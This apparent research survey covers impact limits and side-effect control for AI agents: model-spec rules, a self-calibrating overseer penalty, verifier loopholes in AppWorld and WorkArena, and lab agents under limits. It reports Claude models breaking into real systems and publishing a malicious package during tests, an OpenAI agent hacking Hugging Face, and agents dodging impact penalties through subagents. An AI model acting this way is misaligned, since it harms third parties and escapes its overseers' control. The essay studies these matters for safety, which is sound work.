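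Under this arrangement the limit applies by default until the person says what they want, much as the best assistant in the delayed specification game stops hedging once it learns its goal. A user who asks the agent to delete an old project has given it permission to do so, but can't give permission on behalf of colleagues who keep files in the same folder.

A separate root-level rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or a test. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, since an agent that takes its side effects seriously should do the same for its direct effects.

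Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two of the document's examples. Before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes exact limits, such as a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It must stay within them, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In the other example, a user wants the airline to cancel a $150 change fee and tells the model to use any means. Customer service says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers, but the model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

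OpenAI (2025) gave two reasons for such caution in an earlier version of the document. The model may misunderstand what the user wants, so it should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask questions where appropriate. It may also understand the task but make a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, and controlling side effects reduces the damage.

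An agent that knew exactly what people valued could still delete the wrong file, so better value learning would reduce the need for caution about misunderstandings but not about mistakes. The argument that a good value learner makes a limit on impact redundant therefore has a gap, unless the learner can also accurately estimate how often it makes mistakes. The current version puts all the model's failures into one category, whereas Mowshowitz would have kept misaligned goals separate from errors in execution.

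An agent that asked about everything would be useless. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company expects agents to fill in unstated details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. The October version also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because that substitutes the model's judgment for the person's. A user's budget for a London trip therefore protects their authority as well as their money, and the agent has to ask before booking a hotel that exceeds it, even if it has correctly inferred that the user would accept.

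OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect its updated guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions. Mistakes can spread further when a model works with little supervision, and a pause for human confirmation is usually most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. When waiting would cause problems, Claude should look for ways to keep working, for instance by making choices that people can easily see and reverse.

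Anthropic also gives a broader reason, close to the argument for low impact. Claude acts in a world it will often fail to understand, so it should be careful not to casually break or override things it can't replace. If Claude meets an obstacle and is tempted to conclude that the situation isn't real, it should be especially slow to do so and should consider what would be at stake if it were wrong.

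### A penalty that adjusts itself

A written rule works only if the model follows it. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati adapt attainable utility preservation (AUP) into a limit that a separate program can apply to a language model's choices.

AUP requires the attainable utility of every auxiliary reward, which nobody can calculate for an agent that works on the open internet. The new method replaces these values with scores from several *overseers*, which can be weaker and cheaper models. The agent proposes a few actions and rates the usefulness of each as U. The list always includes a safe default action a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Each overseer i gives every action a score qᵢ, and the penalty for action a in state s is

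Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a). The penalty discourages a worrying action as long as the overseers score it differently from the default, even if they disagree about what the agent should do. As in AUP, the penalty counts increases as well as decreases, so it also applies to an action that every overseer prefers to the default.

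After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the action broke a rule. It then changes λ to

λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the average loss that the designers will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. A violation raises λ and a safe action lowers it.

Suppose an office agent is tidying a shared drive. It can delete old folders, move them to an archive or leave them alone, and it rates these actions at 8, 7.5 and 6. Leaving the folders alone is the default. Three overseers' scores for deleting differ from their scores for the default by 5, 4 and 1, so the penalty is 10. For archiving, the differences are 1, 0 and 1, so the penalty is 2. Deleting causes a loss of 1 and the other actions cause none. With α = 0.1, η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the first three updates are:

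| Step | λ | Delete | Archive | Leave alone | Choice | Loss | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.00 | 7.50 | 6 | Delete | 1 | 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 7.10 | 7.32 | 6 | Archive | 0 | 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 7.20 | 7.34 | 6 | Archive | 0 | 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.07 |

λ continues to fall by 0.01 after each safe step. At step 5 it is 0.06, and the agent deletes folders again. If the same choice keeps coming up, the agent settles into one deletion every ten steps, which is exactly the 10% target. The system learns how cautious to be on average, but it never learns that deleting these folders is wrong.

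### The guarantee

Let λ₀ be the starting value of λ, and let λ̄ be a value high enough that the agent always chooses the default. The method guarantees that after n steps

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/n

In the proof, adding up the first n updates shows that the average loss equals α + (λₙ − λ₀)/(ηn), where λₙ is the value after the last update. Once λ reaches λ̄, the agent takes the default, the loss is 0 and λ falls. So λ never exceeds λ̄ by more than one update, which is at most η. Replacing λₙ with λ̄ + η gives the bound.

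In the example, λ̄ is 0.75, the point at which archiving stops being worth its penalty. The bound is 18.5% after 100 steps and 10.85% after 1,000. The agent actually deletes folders 11 times in the first 100 steps. The guarantee doesn't depend on which situations come up, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

It does assume that, for each action, at least one overseer scores it differently from the default. The better the overseers can tell actions apart, the more useful work the agent can still do. If no harmful action is more than B points more useful than the default, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, then λ = B/κ is enough to prevent all of them. For the shared drive, that is 2/10 = 0.2, and the agent can still archive. If the overseers told actions apart so poorly that deleting had a penalty of only 1, λ would have to be 2, and the agent would leave everything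 alone.

### Results on MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI is a set of text adventure games in which people have labeled each choice's ethical violations, such as deception and theft. Overman and Bayati used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no action for doing nothing, so the default was the available action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game, with η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0.

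| Agent | Violations | Highest λ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the default | 0.0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| Unconstrained | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than the unconstrained agent and earned about the same reward. With a target of 5%, it earned 27% less, and it slightly overshot the target, probably because 100 steps were too few for λ to settle. Rewards varied by 7 to 13 points, so the small advantage in reward at 15% may be due to chance. In a separate coding experiment, weaker models also kept a stronger agent's rate of harmful changes close to the chosen targets.

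### What the calibration cannot cover

The system relies on a judge to observe the losses. A delay of up to D steps in observing them adds only D/n to the bound, but in many real settings reliable judgments are rare or the judge is another fallible model. On MACHIAVELLI, separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 detected the violations. The agent was also Sonnet 4.5, so judge and agent may share blind spots. If the judge misses a harmful action, the system records a loss of 0 and lowers λ.

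The default also has to be safe. If it isn't, as with doing nothing in the car on the winding road, a higher λ increases the danger.

Overman and Bayati say that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls only the long-run rate of violations. A 1% target permits about 100 violations in 10,000 actions, and any of them could delete the only copy of a file. The method becomes more cautious only after the damage, which may be irreversible.

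The basic method even lets an agent offset a run of violations with earlier safe steps. With α and η both at 0.1, 1,000 safe steps lower λ by 10. The agent could then commit about 111 violations in a row before λ returned to its earlier value, and its average violation rate over all those steps would still be 10%. A variant in the same paper prevents this by keeping λ at or above 0.

AUP was designed to work without any information about the true reward. This version needs ongoing judgments about what counts as harm, which is a form of value learning, but it keeps only one number from everything it observes.

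### Models that mistook real systems for simulations

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them access to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. CNA reports that OpenAI also disclosed that, during testing, one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

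Even a small doubt that the servers were simulated should have kept the models from breaking in. If breaking in is worth 1 when a server is simulated and −100 when it is real, then breaking in is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 99% sure the server is simulated.

This calculation doesn't help an agent that is wrongly 99.9% sure the server isn't real. OpenAI's root-level rule would help, because it requires the agent to act as though the server were real, regardless of its estimate. Anthropic's constitution already included a warning to Claude in January against concluding too easily that a situation is unreal, and Claude models still made this mistake.

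### Labeling what each tool does

An agent can't follow a rule about irreversible actions unless it knows which actions are irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has a label for its effect on the world. Each label comes with a rule:

| Effect | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Work out the date of next Friday | Skip it if the answer is already known |
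| Read | Search a calendar | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Move a meeting | First read whatever it will change |
| Destructive | Delete an event or send an email | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

The labels depend on an action's consequences. Sending an email, for example, only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. A program can then replay an agent's actions and check them against the rules without a human judge or another model.

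Before training, the small language model Qwen3-4B deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times on the standard test. Training raised its success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of tasks and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Asking for confirmation carried over less well, because the model had associated it with the names of particular tools and often didn't ask before using unfamiliar ones. Adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little.

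Agents also cause side effects when they don't know whether an earlier action worked. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li, in which leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had been delivered twice. Adding a unique code to each request, so that the receiving system could recognize a repeat, reduced the rate from 28% to 4%. This fix is made in the tool, so the agent doesn't have to do anything new.

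### Deciding which actions to check

People can't approve every action, so a practical system has to choose where to spend their attention. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, choose the level of checking that minimizes

γ × p × c + cost of the check

where p is the chance that the action is a mistake, c is how much harm it would do, and γ is the share of mistakes that the check would miss.

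Suppose p is 0.2 for three actions. For a search with c = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.02 if the agent runs it unchecked and about 0.03 if it verifies the search first, so the agent runs it unchecked. For a reversible edit with c = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.10 unchecked and about 0.05 if the agent first tries the edit in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system. For an irreversible payment with c = 0.9, it is 0.18 unchecked and about 0.06 with a person's approval. An agent that considered only its uncertainty would treat all three actions alike, because p is the same for each.

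Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of allocating checks in simulated tasks of 20 actions each. All the methods in this table except the first used the same amount of computing on checks.

| Method | Tasks with a seriously harmful mistake | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Check the most uncertain actions | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Check the actions with the highest p × c | 5.8% | 12.6% |
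| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.5% | 0% |
| CASEL with a risk budget for each task | 11.8% | 4.3% |

Most of the benefit came from choosing each check based on whether the action could be reversed. Limiting a task's total risk made the results worse, because once a task had reached its limit, the system used checks on later actions that carried little risk. The researchers assumed how well each check works, including that a person's approval stops 96% of mistakes, so the simulation compares ways of allocating checks but doesn't show how much harm they would prevent in practice.

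### Benchmarks that overlook the extra change

Developers use benchmarks to compare agents and sometimes to reward them in training. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether two of these benchmarks detect when an agent completes its task but also makes a change nobody asked for.

In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who owe money for a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. When Abrich added a fourth that duplicated one of them, the benchmark still accepted the solution, because its tests match each request to the person who owes the money but don't count the requests. Abrich examined 16 kinds of task and found five in which repeating the last action changed the stored data. The tests missed the repeat in two of those five. A simple check on the number of new records caught every duplicate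 and still accepted every correct solution.

WorkArena tests agents on forms in a web browser. When it checked forms only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had also filled in an unrequested field. Submitting the form loaded a new page, which erased the benchmark's record of unexpected changes. Checking after every entry caught some of these changes, but not an extra text or reference field that the agent filled in last.

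Neither benchmark passed a run that Abrich had confirmed to contain missing or incorrect work. The comparison favors this result somewhat, because Abrich designed the errors after reading the benchmarks' code. The figures also don't show how often agents make such changes on their own. Still, AppWorld's own test runs include 29 failed attempts in which an agent sent the same payment request twice.

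Three published training methods use sets of AppWorld tasks that appear to include the dinner. They would give the duplicate request full reward, so training would neither encourage nor correct it. A self-adjusting penalty based on losses from these tests would do worse, since it would weaken after every duplicate.

### Rules in words and penalties in numbers

A written rule can distinguish deleting a folder of old photos at a user's request from deleting it unasked, even though both leave the computer in the same state. A numerical penalty is the same for both unless the overseers read the request, in which case they are interpreting language too. A written rule can also distinguish closing a door that the agent left open from putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, a distinction that troubled AUP's designers. And a rule can require the agent to tell the user about a side effect,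 which a penalty of any size cannot do by itself.

But the agent has to interpret the rule and can reason its way around it, as the models in the cybersecurity tests did when they dismissed signs that the systems were real. A penalty outside the model doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, although overseers who received the same false briefing might make the same mistake. A penalty can also add up small doubts. If five overseers each change their score by one point, the total is five, even if none of them would have objected alone. Designers can adjust λ without retraining the model, and unlike a written instruction to be careful, a penalty gives them a measured rate of violations to compare with a target.

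The two can work together. A payment card with a $4,000 limit would enforce the London budget even if the model ignored its instructions, but it would not stop the model from inventing a death in the family to save $150.

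## A research agent whose experiments change the world

An agent that books a trip or tidies a shared drive needs to change very little, so a limit on side effects rarely stops it from finishing. Research is harder to limit. An agent looking for a cure or a new material may have to change the world to test its idea, and if the idea works, the result may change the world far more.

### Experiments, uses and accidents

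It helps to separate three kinds of change:

- *Experimental changes* are the ones an experiment can't do without, such as giving a drug to volunteers.
- *Changes from use* happen when someone publishes the result or acts on it, as when hospitals adopt the drug.
- *Side effects* include accidents such as a chemical spill in the laboratory.

The amounts vary widely between projects:

| Project | Experimental changes | Changes from use |
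|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Almost none, apart from the computing | Usually small, but a fast way to factor large numbers would break much of today's encryption |
| Testing reactions in small plastic plates | A little liquid and some waste | A cheaper product |
| Field trial of a new crop | Planted fields, and pollen that may reach other plants | New crops across a whole region |
| Releasing mosquitoes whose altered genes spread by themselves | Possibly the whole mosquito population | The same change, already made |

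OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also contrasts mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate ideas without touching the physical world, with biology, where they need a laboratory. A limit on impact therefore barely hinders a mathematical agent while it works, but it hinders an agent that can learn only from field trials much more.

### When the agent has to build something to learn

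In the marsh example, an agent could wait one period for someone to tell it whether a marsh mattered. Waiting was worth 6.3, and draining the marsh immediately was worth 1. Now suppose nobody knows whether the marsh matters, and the agent can find out only by draining a fraction f of it and watching what happens, for instance to floods downstream. Assume gains and losses are proportional to the area drained.

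Draining the fraction f is worth f on average. One period later, the agent knows the answer. With probability 0.7 the marsh doesn't matter, and the agent drains the rest for a gain of 10(1 − f). Otherwise it stops. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plan is worth

f + 0.9 × 0.7 × 10(1 − f) = 6.3 − 5.3f

The agent should start draining now, but only part of the marsh. For any f below 1, this is better than draining all of it at once. It is also better than waiting, because an agent that only waits never learns anything.

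Next, add a penalty of λ per unit of change, where draining the whole marsh counts as one unit. The agent pays it both for the experiment and for draining the rest, so the plan is worth

f(1 − λ) + 0.63(10 − λ)(1 − f)

| Fraction the agent must drain to learn the answer | Value with no penalty | λ above which the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
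| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

If the agent already knew that the marsh didn't matter, it would drain it at any λ below 10. At λ = 5, it would drain the whole marsh if told that this was harmless, but it would refuse to drain half of it to find out. As λ rises, the agent stops experimenting long before it stops acting on what it knows. This is because the experiment incurs a penalty whatever the result, but most of the gain comes only if the result is good.

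The agent's estimates already include the possible loss of 20, so the penalty only protects against mistakes in those estimates. If the estimates are right, refusing the experiment at f = 0.5 gives up 3.65 without any benefit.

The same calculation applies when the agent is uncertain about what people want. Residents may not know whether they would like a city center without cars until the council closes some streets. A limit on impact that prevents the agent from closing any streets directly obstructs value learning, because the agent then has to rely on what residents predict about their own reactions.

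### Information that comes only from acting

The delayed specification game leaves this problem out, because its assistant can't affect when the answer comes. In 1984, the economist A. M. Freeman pointed out a similar gap in Arrow and Fisher's model, and Miller and Lad did so independently that year in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*. If an owner can learn about a tract of land only by developing it, the possibility of learning becomes a reason to develop some of it now.

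Fisher and Hanemann agree, and they call this *dependent learning*. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. In *independent learning*, the information arrives by itself or comes from a separate study. They think dependent learning is less common when the main uncertainty is about environmental damage or the benefits of preservation. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of a region's plants without anyone building there. In the published version of the paper, they describe their result that option value is positive as surprisingly robust to different assumptions about learning.

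Leaving things alone can even produce more information. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in a survey also titled *Quasi-Option Value*, says that dependent learning undermines the usual results, but that learning will increase with conservation in many circumstances. For example, an experiment that drains a marsh may produce some evidence, but it also destroys the evidence biologists could have gathered from the living marsh.

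A research agent should therefore look for a smaller study before it runs a large one, even if the smaller study is less reliable. Suppose that draining half the marsh gives a certain answer, while draining 1% gives an answer that is right 90% of the time. The large experiment is worth 3.65. After the small one, the agent drains the rest only if the result is favorable. The result is correctly favorable with probability 0.63 and wrongly favorable with probability 0.03, so the plan is worth

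0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 × (0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 20) ≈ 5.1

The small experiment is better, even though it sometimes leads the agent to drain a marsh that matters. At λ = 5 it is still worth 2.1, while the large experiment is worth −0.4. A penalty steers the agent toward a good small experiment if one exists, but may stop the research otherwise.

Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development is needed to get the information. Freeman had assumed that any development would reveal everything, in which case the owner should build as little as possible. If a larger project reveals more, an intermediate size may be best. Suppose that draining a fraction f of the marsh gives a definite answer with probability √f and no answer otherwise, and that an agent with no answer acts on the old odds. Without a penalty, the agent does best to drain about 34% of the marsh, which gives it a 58% chance of an answer.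 With the penalty at λ = 5, it drains about 9%, which cuts the damage from the experiment by about three-quarters but halves the chance of an answer to 29%.

### Why the earlier hedges discourage discoveries

*Attainable utility preservation* penalizes the agent for becoming better at its auxiliary goals as well as worse, and a discovery can make it better at many goals at once. Suppose a new catalyst would raise the attainable utility of every auxiliary reward from 100 to 200. If the agent's estimates leave out discoveries it hasn't yet made, the change equals the original value it is divided by, so the penalty is λ. An action that left the agent unable to pursue any goal would have the same penalty. A discovery that raised attainable utility tenfold would have a penalty of 9λ.

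More farsighted estimates have the opposite problem. If they include the option of running the same experiment one step later, then with γ = 0.996 the attainable utility after doing nothing is already 199.2, so the penalty nearly disappears, however much the catalyst might change the world. Neither version distinguishes a discovery that people want from one they would regret.

An agent can also avoid a penalty on gains by building another agent. Naiff and Goel report that such a penalty does not count the abilities of an independent subagent. A research agent might therefore set up a separate automated laboratory if building it incurs little penalty. A penalty on losses is harder to avoid this way, because creating the subagent does not restore the abilities that the first agent lost.

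A *quantilizer* works poorly for results that people rarely achieve. Suppose that only one in a million plans drawn from human chemists would lead to a cure. Designers would have to set q at about one in a million for the agent to pick such a plan reliably, and the bound on expected hidden cost would then be a million times the expected cost of ordinary plans. A disaster that follows from one ordinary plan in a billion could follow from up to one in 1,000 of the agent's choices. If a disaster follows from one ordinary plan in a million, the bound gives no protection.

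Designers could use a better base distribution, such as the plans specialists would propose. If specialists would propose the successful plan one time in 100, q = 0.01 is enough, and the hidden harm rises at most a hundredfold. But if specialists were that likely to propose it, they might well have found the cure already.

The Golden Handcuffs agent's optimizing policy leaves simple, unprecedented events to its mentors when L is large enough, and the first synthesis of a new material could be such an event. A mentor would then have to run the experiment first, but may know no more than the agent about what will happen. A chemist who has handled a hundred related compounds can give useful advice about the next one, but is much less able to advise on a new class of compounds.

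*Inverse reward design* has the same difficulty when the agent plans for the worst case. The agent would avoid a new material for the same reason it avoided a pot of gold.

### Can a limit be neutral, safe and useful?

Rohin Shah, who worked on the algorithm that infers preferences from the state of the world, has raised a general version of this objection. An impact measure should be objective (independent of human values), be safe enough to prevent every catastrophe, and leave the AI able to do useful things. Shah thinks these are hard to combine and expects a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two. In Shah's view, researchers who design impact measures usually aim for objectivity and safety and say little about usefulness.

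Turner once suggested, with low confidence, that designers might have to "choose two" from a slightly different list: large effects, no ontology, and few or no assumptions about values. An *ontology* here is a ready-made description of the kinds of things that exist, such as patients, rivers and power stations. Turner could see how AUP might produce small good effects with neither an ontology nor information about values. Turner thought an agent with an ontology might achieve large benefits and still avoid catastrophes without many assumptions about what people prefer. This is more optimistic than Shah's view because it lets a good description of the world replace some knowledge of values.

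Naiff and Goel introduce low-impact agency with a task that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed. An AI has to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate, and do nothing else. The intended result is tiny, but the task requires technology far beyond what people have, so the AI might need to invent new instruments and run many experiments. A penalty strict enough to guarantee that the AI does nothing else might also block that work.

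Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objects that people may want AI for the work that a limit on impact discourages. They might use it to negotiate agreements, improve institutions, build safer AI and manage a quickly changing world. He doubts that the bad outcomes in such a world would involve more objective impact than the good ones. On this view, low impact is most useful if people have already decided not to transform the world and mainly want to avoid doing so by accident.

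These objections are strongest when one agent has to both discover something and put it to use. A drug can save millions of lives, but the agent can test it in a laboratory and leave others to make and distribute it. For such projects, designers can limit the agent's impact during the research and leave the large change to people. They can't do this when the experiment itself is the large change, as with the self-spreading mosquito genes.

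### Pilots and exemptions

A small pilot limits the damage even if the agent is confidently wrong. If the marsh does matter, a pilot that drains a tenth of it loses 2, while draining all of it loses 20. This protection requires only that somebody enforces the pilot's size and checks the result before the agent goes further, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own estimate of the risk.

Small experiments can't answer some questions. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, researchers need to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A pilot with 100 patients has only a 1% chance. Pilots also fail when the effect keeps growing after the experiment ends, because the size of the first step is then a poor guide to the total change.

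People can approve an experiment and exempt it from the penalty. With λ = 5 and f = 0.5, the penalty would then apply only to draining the second half of the marsh. The plan would be worth 0.5 + 0.63 × 5 × 0.5 ≈ 2.1 instead of −0.4, so the agent would run the experiment and still weigh the penalty when deciding whether to drain the rest.

But an exemption gives the agent a reason to do more of whatever is exempt. Each unit of exempt draining is worth 1 on average, while each unit left until after the answer is worth 0.63(10 − λ). Once λ passes about 8.4, exempt draining is worth more, so the agent does best to drain the whole marsh and call it an experiment. People therefore have to approve a specific size for the experiment as well as its purpose. This resembles targeted-impact quantilization, except that the approval covers a single experiment.

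### A chemistry laboratory in Toronto

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) described an agent that worked under limits of this kind. The University of Toronto team tested which of six oxidant systems would best turn a simple compound, p-toluidine, into an azo dye. They used each system at four strengths and added four controls, making 28 reactions in one plate. Each reaction was 0.2 mL, so the whole plate held less than 6 mL of liquid.

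The agent proposed the set of reactions, chemists reviewed it, and people prepared the plate. The agent did not mix any chemicals. Its job was then to choose which reactions to measure, send them to an instrument that separates and weighs molecules, and interpret the results.

Before the campaign, the agent drafted its own limits and a researcher approved them. The limits covered the objective, the measurement method, the amount of each sample, the number of injections into the instrument and the wells the agent could use. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act, and could revoke it or use an emergency stop. The agent couldn't control the instrument directly, and each request first passed through a series of software checks.

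The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| A campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

The agent's longest period without a message from a researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours. In that time it submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results. It correctly identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant and flagged two wells where the sample transfer had apparently failed.

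The human team bypassed the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for measurements of every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the team wrote the new limit directly into its record. The agent used only 20 injections, but Liu and colleagues still describe the direct edit as a weakness, because a limit offers little assurance if someone can change it without a new approval.

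The researchers then replayed the stored measurements to see how the agent would choose when allowed fewer injections. With one or two injections, it never identified the best reaction. With four, it succeeded in two of three runs, and with eight or more, every time. It typically measured the best reaction on about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In a single run with enough injections for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best reaction only on its 21st injection.

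A limit can therefore hinder or help learning. One or two injections were too few to learn the answer, but a moderate limit led the agent to choose more informative measurements. The evidence that a limit can help is thin, because it depends on one run with the largest budget, one plate and one model, Claude Opus 5.

The checks were also limited to controlling which requests reached the instrument. They didn't assess whether an experiment was hazardous, and nobody tested the emergency stop during the campaign. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this gap by translating written laboratory rules into checks that a program can run during an experiment. In its tests, the share of unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%.

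### When a company sells the result

A larger project shows how a contained experiment can still lead to changes outside the laboratory. In February 2026, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT-5 had designed experiments for its robotic laboratory. Over six rounds, the system tested 36,000 mixtures for making proteins and reduced the cost of a standard test protein from $698 to $422 per gram.

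In the autonomous lab built by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, people chose the goal and set the experimental guardrails in advance, Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (2026) in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*. A program checked every design, including the layout of the plates, before the robots carried it out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, the robots used plates that each hold hundreds of tiny reactions. The mixtures use machinery taken from cells but no growing cells, so they are easier to contain than a living culture.

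Ginkgo Bioworks now sells the improved mixture. Customers may use it to make proteins they couldn't previously afford, and the checks on plate layout don't cover those uses. The company, not GPT-5, put the mixture on sale, but this was a foreseeable consequence of the research.

Testing many mixtures carries different risks from selling one of them. Suppose a laboratory drew 36,000 recipes at random from those that chemists ordinarily use, tested them all and sold the best. Each test would be as safe as an ordinary experiment. But because the recipe on sale would be the best of 36,000, it could be up to 36,000 times as likely as an ordinary recipe to have a given hidden fault. This laboratory is simpler than Ginkgo's, where GPT-5 improved its recipes between rounds. For a project like this, extra caution is most valuable between the last experiment and the first sale.

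### Who answers for the use?

In a discussion after Turner's AXRP interview, a listener asked whether low impact still means anything if people later use an AI's results to build a high-impact AI. Turner thought it did, because by the end of its experiments the first AI has not changed what people can achieve, and people are responsible if they then choose to build something dangerous.

Another participant pointed out that the answer depends on how the agent models people. If it considers what people could achieve by acting in any way they liked, new knowledge does not reduce what they can achieve. If it instead predicts what they will actually do, and expects them to misuse a result, it will count publishing that result as harmful. Turner replied that the interview described a way of thinking about impact and did not prescribe how an AI should calculate it.

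Neither model suits a research agent in every case. An agent that ignores the predictable uses of its results could publish instructions for a weapon without any penalty, while one that counts them all would be penalized for every life that a new drug saved. To treat the weapon and the drug differently, the agent needs some knowledge of what people want.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the AI's message from the impact penalty. The penalty would compare two worlds that contain the same message, one with the AI switched on and one with it switched off. To make the second world possible, a backup system sends random messages when the AI is off. The AI then has no reason to avoid sending a surprising or useful answer, but it is still penalized for affecting the world in any other way. The message can still be unsafe, because the penalty ignores any harm that follows from it, such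 as harm from a recipe with a hidden danger.

In a second version, people announce later whether the advice was good, and the AI has low impact compared with worlds where the same announcement is made. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, or a random selector does if the AI is off, and people later announce that the chosen stock outperformed the others. The world with the AI on should then resemble one in which the random selector picked the best stock by luck. A laboratory could do the same with 1,000 candidate compounds and an announcement that the chosen one works.

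This arrangement has the same limit as a quantilizer. Random selection succeeds with probability 1/1,000, so any harm is at most 1,000 times as likely in the successful worlds as under random selection overall. If random selection would find a cure only one time in a million, that limit is again a million times. The exemption works best for choosing among options that people would already have considered trying.

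### Splitting a discovery between two AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein's method for aiming the asteroid laser has two AIs each supply one coordinate. The same method might work for research that divides into parts that are useless on their own. For instance, each AI could calculate half of a recipe.

Laboratory work makes this hard to arrange, because each AI has to assume that the other is off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that if two robots notice each other, their behavior will become undefined. A shared database of results, like the one in Toronto, would reveal the AIs to each other just as easily.

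Armstrong and Levinstein also considered letting an AI form general concepts of low impact while it assumes that the other AI is off, then apply those concepts when both are active. But some concepts that work perfectly when the other AI is off fail badly when it is on. They give the example of a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. People would reject that rule as artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude all such rules.

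Several low-impact AIs could also together produce a large effect that nobody planned. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch rather than a general solution. Indifference also lets the two laser AIs cooperate. Someone would still have to check what the combined outputs do.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a research system called *Scientist AI* that would not run experiments. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. Its inference machine then combines the theories to estimate how likely a given answer to a question is to be true.

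The Scientist AI proposal is based on the argument that an AI poses the loss-of-control dangers it addresses only if the AI has intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. The Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could only output probabilities. It would start afresh with every question, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next. The system hasn't been built, and the methods behind it have so far worked only on much smaller, specialized problems.

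In each research cycle, the system would propose theories and suggest experiments to help tell them apart. People would then perform or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. A separate copy of the system could estimate the chance that an experiment or answer would cause harm, and withhold it if that chance was above a threshold.

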